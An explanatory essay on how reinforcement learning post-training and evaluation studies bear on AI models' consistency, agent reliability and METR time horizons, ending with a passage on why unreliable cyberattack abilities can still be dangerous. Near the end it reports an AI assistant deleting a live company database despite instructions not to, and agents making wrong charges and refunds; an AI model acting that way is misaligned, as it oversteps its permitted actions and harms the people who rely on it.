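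The AIMO Interpretability Challenge comes close to this design. Half of its 180 problems are unpublished, and mathematicians have been turning the problems into templates that can generate many altered versions. The organizers include only cases in which a model consistently solves the original problem. Entrants then predict, partly from the model's internal activity, whether it will still succeed after a given kind of change to the problem. In an early trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, a method based on the model's confidence while it worked was right about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

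## Post-training: from occasional to dependable success

A model that solves a problem on one try in twenty is useful mainly to people who can check its answers. Developers can use the same checks to train the model until it usually succeeds on the first try. This method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding models. It clearly makes success more frequent, but researchers disagree about whether it also gives models new abilities.

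### Making correct attempts more likely

Training repeats four steps on a large set of problems:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code on tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, each attempt gets a score relative to its group: (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
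4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely.

If only one of 16 attempts is correct, it scores about +3.9 and the others score −0.26 each, so a rare success has a strong effect on training.

Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts. About 56% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one success. If each round of training doubles the odds of success, which start at 1 to 19, the success rate passes 60% after five rounds and reaches 93% after eight. Over those eight rounds, the chance that four attempts all succeed rises from about 6 in a million to 75%.

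Doubling the odds of success doesn't help if they are zero. When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the group average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 is hardly better, because only about one group in 600 would contain a success.

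*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tested four training methods, three of them meant to cope with scarce rewards, on a puzzle in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. With three branches of three nodes, the model began with about 20% success, and all four methods worked. With ten branches of ten nodes, the model began with no success, and none of the methods changed that.

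Adding puzzles with five branches of five nodes eventually enabled the model to solve the large ones. Other easy puzzles taught it shortcuts instead. For example, after practicing on two-branch puzzles, the model often explored only two branches of a ten-branch puzzle before answering. Reinforcement learning can therefore create a narrow heuristic as well as strengthen a good method.

### One attempt and 256 attempts

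Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested base models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual problems, before and after reinforcement learning. They gave both versions the same prompts and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

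Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in newer models on 120 AIME competition problems. These are some of the results from both studies:

| Model and problems | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 256 attempts, before | 256 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, training problems (Yue and colleagues) | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
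| Qwen2.5-7B, new problems from the same source (Yue and colleagues) | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 10.3% | 19.8% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) | 19.8% | 28.3% | 68.3% | 66.8% |

Even very weak abilities can raise the scores for 256 attempts, because a model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

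Yue and colleagues conclude that training sharpens abilities the base model already has. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' successes. When the researchers read a base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely got right, they found at least one sound solution for 24.

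The table also shows that longer training had limited benefits on new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, first-attempt success rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the new ones. Over the same period, the share of new problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later training seems to have fitted the model to the training problems.

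Training also made the model's failures less random and more concentrated on particular problems. On one benchmark, more problems had success rates near 100% after training, but more also had a success rate of zero.

Models do not always lose the problems they rarely solved before this training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model from step 200 to step 2,600. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, though that is only about three more problems out of 128. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after ordinary training, a model no longer solved 6.3% of the problems its base model could solve, but did solve 5.4% that the base model had not. Some of these changes may be luck, since a problem with a very low success rate may be solved in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next.

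### Problems the base model never solved

Other experiments produced successes that were practically absent beforehand. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so no model could have seen it in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found no complete solution in 128 tries, and it made no progress with ordinary pass-or-fail training.

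The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This alone produced very few complete solutions, but enough for pass-or-fail training to continue from there. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped, and the finished model solved the whole family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but the networks that learned modular addition had memorized their training examples before the jump, whereas this model was still failing on its training puzzles.

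In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) could check every step of their model's solutions. They pretrained a small transformer to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right letter. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 tries.

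It did so by merging steps. If "ae" can become "c" and "bc" can become "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. Early in training, the model mainly got better at applying single rules. Merged steps became more common than single ones only after about 12,500 iterations. The harder problems were hard because their step-by-step solutions exceeded a length limit, so the pretrained model might have solved more of them with a higher limit.

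For comparison, a model trained only to imitate its own successful attempts took many invalid shortcuts. An attempt can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and the model learns to copy that step too. Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed attempts, which probably explains why it led to fewer of these shortcuts.

In some studies, the new ability came partly from outside the model. Cai and colleagues gave models a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems per round, followed by reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the success rate within 256 attempts was 9.8 points higher than in the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), accuracy on one text-manipulation task stayed below 3% with direct reinforcement learning. When supervised training came first,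 it brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. These results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues, who also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends the range of problems a model can solve.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) offer a way to reconcile the findings in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models on word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Within that range, reinforcement learning made the models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but not more likely to succeed at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could already solve occasionally, raised the 128-attempt success rate on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. Training on problems that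 were much too hard did not produce these gains.

Part of the disagreement is about whether solving a new problem by doing familiar steps more reliably counts as a new ability or as sharpening an old one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that improving the individual steps can create solutions the base model lacked. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will get all ten right about 6 times in a million, so even 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the full solution about 60% of the time.

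This training seems able to sometimes take a model beyond what its base model can practically solve, though the clearest examples involve artificial tasks and models with at most 4 billion parameters. There is still good evidence that ordinary pass-or-fail training on familiar mathematics and coding problems mostly makes existing success more frequent. We don't know how far commercial developers' much larger training runs take models beyond their base models, because outsiders cannot make the same comparison.

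### Robustness to unfamiliar problems and odd text

A model that succeeds more often on one kind of problem may still fail on related ones. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. In almost all cases, models that had mastered each skill failed to combine them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training helped with longer problems and new arrangements of steps, but some arrangements remained fragile even when they had no more levels of steps than others.

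Robustness to unusual input can come from an earlier stage of post-training. Models normally receive each word split into tokens in one fixed way. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the same text differently, for example into single letters. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its original performance with random splits and 90.8% with single letters. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

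Base models given such text wrote near-nonsense, such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues tested models after each stage of training and found that most of the improvement came from instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Separating the request from the response was important because a base model continues whatever text it receives. It seems to process oddly split words as misspellings, so it produces more misspellings. An instruction-tuned model can answer normally even when the request looks strange.

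The base models' garbled replies were sometimes relevant to the question, so the models had apparently understood part of it. Much of this robustness therefore came from a change in how the models respond rather than from a new ability to read the text.

### How long late skills last

A skill that is dependable when a model is released can also weaken when a customer trains the model for another purpose. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages. In one version, the models learned from general web text, then text about music, and finally text about chemistry.

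Some models had also seen part of the music data during the first stage. Right after the second stage, this early exposure made almost no difference to how well they predicted music text, so a test at release would not have shown its benefit. After the chemistry training, though, these models had lost less of what they had learned about music.

When the total amount of music data was fixed, moving more of it into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. The researchers suggest that early exposure lets a model store the skill in more specialized features, which later training disturbs less. They measured text prediction rather than task success and did not use reinforcement learning, so skills strengthened by rewards may last longer or fade faster.

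### Weak, hidden or rarely used

A low success rate before post-training can mean that the ability is weak, that something else in the model's behaviour hides it, or that the model seldom uses a method it already has. For ordinary mathematics problems, the evidence best supports the last explanation.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model two ways of solving equations in an artificial number system. Each suited a different kind of problem, but the model chose between them at random and got about 80% of short problems right. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, which raised its accuracy on longer problems to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60%, and no new method appeared.

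Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that a few token choices also accounted for much of the improvement on competition problems. They had the base model write solutions, but wherever its top choice of token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain in first-attempt success. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35% of the gain. But forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points cut its success rate by more than half, so the timing of such words matters.

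The 4% figure understates the change, because each substituted token affects everything the base model writes afterwards. Still, the base model could carry out most of a successful solution with help on certain choices. Bangera and Gupta also found little internal change in their small model. A simple classifier could detect inserted arithmetic errors from the model's activity about equally well throughout training.

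The letter-rewriting puzzles fit the first explanation better, since the model had the individual rules but could not yet combine them reliably. Handling oddly split text is closer to a hidden ability. Dahiya and Blondin traced name-tracking failures during pretraining to a simple wrong rule that was later replaced, but none of these studies showed post-training replacing such a rule in a base model. These post-training results are therefore good evidence that inconsistent abilities can become consistent, but much weaker evidence that they begin as shortcuts.

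## Agents and everyday questions: how far dependable success lags behind first success

Reinforcement learning can make a model succeed more often on problems with checkable answers. People increasingly use such models as agents, which take many steps using tools like a web browser, a database or a code editor. An agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. If it books the wrong flight on one request in ten, running it again doesn't get the money back, so users need to know how often it succeeds as well as whether it can.

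Several groups have measured how far dependable success lags behind first success. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they define reliability differently.

### Fifteen models, five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test mentioned earlier, in which simulated customers ask for refunds or booking changes. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

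Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After an agent finished a task, they asked it how confident it was. They also had a language model check whether the agent had broken any rules, such as the rule to verify a customer's identity.

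To measure consistency, they took the share of successful runs on each task, p, and calculated

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Even occasional failures lower the score considerably, since a 90% success rate gives only 0.64. An agent that succeeds on 60% of its tries at every task scores 0.04, while one that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. The second agent is much easier to manage, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

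Measuring consistency over five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are, because by chance the runs often agree more than the agent's true success rate would suggest. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every try would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, and one with a 90% chance would score 0.71 instead of 0.64.

### What improved and what barely did

Accuracy climbed over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models, but overall reliability rose only slightly. The overall reliability score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness to altered conditions, and how well the agent predicts its own success. This score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

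Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably. The newest models also broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Consistency improved much less. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and their token use varied widely. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order.

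Nearly all the models handled failing tools and altered formats well, so those tests left little room to show progress. Paraphrased instructions caused more trouble, and the latest models were only modestly better at handling them. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that an agent can recover from a technical fault but fail when its instructions are reworded. This may be because a failing tool usually returns an error message, while nothing alerts an agent that has misread a request.

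Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a task. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the study's online dashboard, presents this as a sign that larger models alone will not solve the problem.

At least part of this pattern may come from the formula for the consistency score, which would make it less worrying. A weak model that fails a task every time gets a consistency score of 1. If a stronger model succeeds on 70% of its tries at the same task, its score is only 0.16, even though it is the better model. Some models also became more consistent as GAIA's tasks got harder, possibly because they failed the harder tasks more consistently. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, avoids this problem because a model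 that always fails scores 0.

The models also did not all run with the same amount of randomness. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting and ran at their defaults. Several of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from this difference. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others despite this, so the true improvement in consistency may be larger than measured.

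### Whether reliability comes free with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study, against the objection that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from always right. The models under study may stay that way, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Someone who knows only the accuracy of the two 60% agents described above cannot tell them apart.

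That is a good reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't show that reliability needs its own solution. On any fixed set of tasks, an agent whose accuracy keeps rising towards 100% must eventually become consistent too. Both benchmarks still contained many tasks that the models solved only some of the time, which could partly explain the study's results.

Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and recommend choosing and weighting the measures according to what an agent is for.

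The larger weakness is the small amount of evidence. The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools) for each. It includes only 26 τ-bench tasks, so a single task can move an average by almost 4 percentage points. A different scaffold might have caught more mistakes. The results are good evidence that accuracy can rise a long way without much gain in consistency, but the finding of almost no progress on GAIA may not hold for other kinds of work.

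### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Inconsistency is not very surprising in agents' tasks, which have many steps where something can go wrong, but it is more surprising on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, some with images. The questions included counting the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

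The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires the model to be consistently right across repeated tries and across the variants. The benchmark therefore combines inconsistency and sensitivity to small changes, two of the three meanings of "brittle".

The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once on every family. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

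Much of that drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower score therefore does not show that changing the question made the model less accurate.

The weakest model scored only 18.6% on family pass^4, although it also succeeded at least once on nearly every family. Judged by whether it succeeded in one of several tries, it would look almost as good as GPT-6.2 Astra. Basic ability was nearly universal on these questions, and the models differed mainly in how dependably they used it. The models that did best on single tries were also highly reliable, which fits the idea that reliability follows capability better than the GAIA results do.

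Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. If a model has misread which mugs are steaming, longer reasoning may repeat the mistake. The perception errors may therefore come from an ability that is missing or weak, at least on some images, rather than from a sound ability used unreliably.

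### Why the exam makes models look worse than everyday use would

Kelly and colleagues started from social-media posts about silly mistakes by AI models, sorted the mistakes into types, and wrote new questions of the same types, rather than drawing questions at random from ordinary life. Each original question, or seed, had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and a lighter version, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would seem absurd.

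This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the selection removed the many questions that every model in the group answered correctly. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A 3% error rate on the exam could correspond to a far lower rate in daily use.

Some seeds may also be easy questions that a model happened to get wrong. Suppose each of the five models answers a question correctly 99% of the time. About 18% of such questions would still produce at least one failure in 20 tries and so pass the filter. A model retested on them would seem to have improved even if it had not changed.

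The selection could also inflate newer models' scores. Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in May and June 2026 using a group of models that did not include the newer ones, so no question was chosen because GPT-6.2 Astra failed it. If a newer model has weaknesses that its predecessors lacked, the exam might miss them.

### Time horizons

Unlike either of these tests, the nonprofit METR's work follows a long series of models on one scale, ranking tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score them automatically. METR usually runs each model six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%, and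 the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. Both horizons measure how hard a task the model can do, in terms of human working time, rather than how long the agent itself works.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. By August 2025 it had reached 2 hours 17 minutes with GPT-5, but tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that the same model's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

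Later estimates are much less certain. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to test such a model properly. In May 2026, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe progress that is fast and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and gives the doubling time as four months. That pace is plausible for recent models because the rise from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, which took about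 six months, implies a doubling time of about two and a half months at the central estimate, or about five at the bottom of the interval.

### Turning the gap into months

With these figures we can estimate how long a model series takes to go from succeeding half the time at tasks of some length to succeeding 80% of the time. METR's curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

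80% horizon = h / 4^(1/β)

So if β stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. The 80% horizon then reaches any given length only after the 50% horizon has moved ahead by the ratio between them. The number of doublings this takes is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so

lag in months = doubling time × log2(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

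For example, if the ratio is five and the doubling time is seven months, the lag is 7 × 2.32, or about 16 months. GPT-5's ratio was 137 minutes to 25 minutes, or about 5.5.

| Case | Ratio of horizons | Doubling time | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 5 | 7 months | 16 months |
| GPT-5's ratio, long-run pace | 5.5 | 7 months | 17 months |
| GPT-5's ratio, recent pace | 5.5 | 4 months | 10 months |

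At the most recent pace of improvement, models go from 50% to 80% success on tasks of a given length in a little under a year. This lag has shortened because models are improving faster, not because each model has become more reliable relative to the longest tasks it can do.

Reaching 99% success would take much longer. If GPT-5's curve keeps its shape at the extremes, its 99% horizon would be about half a minute, and the lag from 50% to 99% success would be about 33 months at the recent pace or 57 months at the older one. These figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

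### How solid the lag is

The calculation depends on the ratio and the doubling time, not on the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would cancel out of the ratio if it affected short and long tasks equally. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

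The assumption of a fixed slope is less secure. METR reports very similar trends at 50% and 80% success, which supports the assumption. But the ratio of the 50% time horizon to the 80% one was 4.6 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, based on tdo's figures, and 5.5 for GPT-5. The difference may be noise, or the gap may have been widening slightly.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found a more basic problem. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model whose 80% horizon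 falls between 2 and 30 minutes may have an unusually large ratio. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 25 minutes, so its ratio may overstate the lag for later models whose horizons are both well above 30 minutes.

A model may succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR illustrates this with GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It therefore succeeded at least once on about two thirds of the tasks. If each task had six runs, each with an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks and every time on 2%.

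Much of the lag between first success and dependable success is the time models need to master more tasks, rather than to become steadier on tasks they sometimes solve. Repeated tries help only with the third of tasks that models sometimes solve and sometimes fail. The lag therefore measures how long success takes to become common among tasks of a given length. It doesn't show whether a model that completed a particular task yesterday will complete it again tomorrow.

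### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simpler account, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

A task with many steps, any of which can ruin the result, would behave like this. The model is attractive because a single number determines the horizon at every level of reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth. If horizons double every four months, success on tasks of a given length would take between six and seven months to rise from 50% to 80%.

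The measured figures fit Ord's model only roughly. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the actual estimate was 25 minutes. GPT-5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate would imply, given how well it did on long ones. The gap is proportionally larger at 99%, where the horizon is 2 minutes in Ord's model and half a minute on METR's curve. Fithian's flat stretch is also hard to explain if every extra minute adds the same risk.

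One criticism of the model is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed others, so they cannot all have the same failure rate. Ord's idea could still hold for individual tasks, though. If each task had its own constant failure rate, the average success rate over easy and hard tasks would fall more gradually than 2^(−t/h), as it does in the data.

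Critics can also object that an agent can repair its mistakes. An error then matters only if the agent fails to catch it, and a longer task may give the agent more chances to catch its errors. But early mistakes can also mislead an agent later, which would make failure more likely as the task goes on. Researchers cannot separate these effects from data on task length alone. They would also need to know at which step each run went wrong.

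### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most paid work. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they also do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. The November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

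OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports some of the results, which vary too much by task for an average to be informative. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

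*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's data and similar data from Google that benchmark trends greatly overstate what agents can do at work. For the same models, 80% horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also compares the internal figures with a projection of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, giving ratios that imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

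The projections are Naam's estimates from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, not METR measurements. Some of the work tasks may also have been unclear or even impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth were impossible, even a perfect agent would not reach 80%. But such errors would have to be very large to account for a factor of 33.

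The internal results also suggest a wider gap between occasional and dependable success. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably around two hours. That would be about ten times their 80% horizon, compared with 5.5 times for GPT-5 on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough, but we should expect a wider gap when the work is more varied. If some short tasks are hard for reasons unrelated to their length, cutting a job into smaller pieces raises the success rate less than we would predict from METR's curve.

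### Why the measures disagree about progress

The table shows the results that different measures would give for a 30-minute task and for the model as a whole if the 50% horizon kept doubling, the slope matched GPT-5's, and all tasks of the same length were equally hard.

| 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on a 30-minute task | Consistency on that task | Ratio of the two horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
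| 7.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 24% | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 50% | 0 | 5.5 |
| 2 hours | 22 minutes | 76% | 0.26 | 5.5 |
| 8 hours | 88 minutes | 91% | 0.66 | 5.5 |

The same models show different trends depending on how they are tested. Someone who repeats the same 30-minute job with each new model sees steady progress. A researcher who measures consistency with the formula of Rabanser and colleagues sees a decline, then a recovery. Someone who always gives each model the longest tasks it can sometimes do sees no improvement, because the ratio between that length and the length it can handle dependably stays the same.

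The gains in METR's 80% horizon show that agents become more dependable on tasks of a fixed length, at least in well-defined software work. But the low consistency on GAIA shows that there are still many tasks on which agents succeed in some runs and fail in others. Humanity's First Exam reports that a few failures persist even on questions that the same models almost always answer correctly, though the researchers searched for such questions.

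The choice of tasks also affects how reliable models appear. Developers and evaluators tend to replace a benchmark with a harder one once models do well on it, as happened with grade-school mathematics. New benchmarks can therefore show poor reliability every year, even if models have become dependable on everything in the old ones. METR's scale partly avoids this problem by keeping short tasks alongside long ones.

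None of these measures shows why a failure happened. An agent that succeeds on three runs out of five may be using a sound method carelessly, or a heuristic that works only when it happens to take its steps in a favourable order. The delay is therefore clear evidence that dependable success comes later than first success, but much weaker evidence that the agents relied on shortcuts in the meantime.

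### Agents that work without review

The delay matters more when nobody checks the work. A programmer who reads an agent's code before using it can benefit from an agent that is right 90% of the time, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this kind of review with the wide adoption of coding assistants. If the same agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day on its own, about 100 will go wrong. For such a job, the relevant figure is the time horizon at a success rate of 99% or higher, which nobody has measured well.

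People could also review only the tasks on which an agent is not confident, and let it act alone on the rest. This requires the agent to report higher confidence on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong, which good calibration doesn't guarantee. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time, but its reports don't help anyone decide which tasks to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse.

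An Air Canada case shows what can happen when a company does not review a system's output. Rabanser and colleagues describe how a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for a refund within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. Relying on this, the customer bought a full-fare ticket, but Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

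Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that the customer should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote, and ordered it to pay damages.

Rabanser and colleagues say that tests of calibration would have exposed this kind of failure. They probably would have, if the airline had included questions about its refund policy. But we can't tell from one wrong answer whether the chatbot was erratic or always wrong on this point. If it gave every customer the same false answer, it would have scored perfectly on consistency however many times the question was repeated. The airline needed to compare the answers with its written policy, and a single try might have been enough.

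Failures can do even more harm when agents can change things directly. In 2025, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live company database despite instructions not to. In an average success rate, such an error counts the same as a badly formatted reply. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave rule-breaking out of their overall reliability score and report it separately, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time may still be unacceptable for what it does in the other 1%.

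## Cyberattack evaluations: when an unreliable ability is already dangerous

For a company that lets an agent issue refunds, 19 successes in 20 may not be good enough. For someone trying to break into computer networks, one success in 20 may be plenty. If 60 attempts each have an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

Repetition has the opposite effect when every step has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step job without an error only about 82% of the time (0.99^20 ≈ 0.82).

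Which calculation matters depends on how much harm a failure does and how easily someone can recognize a success. If a computer checks the proofs, a mathematician who generates 59 bad ones and one good one has lost only some computing time. But when an agent pays a company's suppliers without review, a wrong payment can be hard to recover, and nobody may notice it for weeks. Breaking into networks is closer to searching for proofs, because attackers can usually tell whether they got in, and if they didn't, they can often try again or move on.

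### When attempts are not independent

The 95% figure would be wrong for a model that always succeeds against 5% of networks and never against the rest. Sixty attempts on a single network would then have the same 5% chance of success as one attempt. But attempts on 60 unrelated networks would still have about a 95% chance of at least one success, and would average three successes, as they would with an erratic model. So whether a model is erratic or patchy matters a great deal to the owner of one network, but hardly at all to a criminal who will accept any victim.

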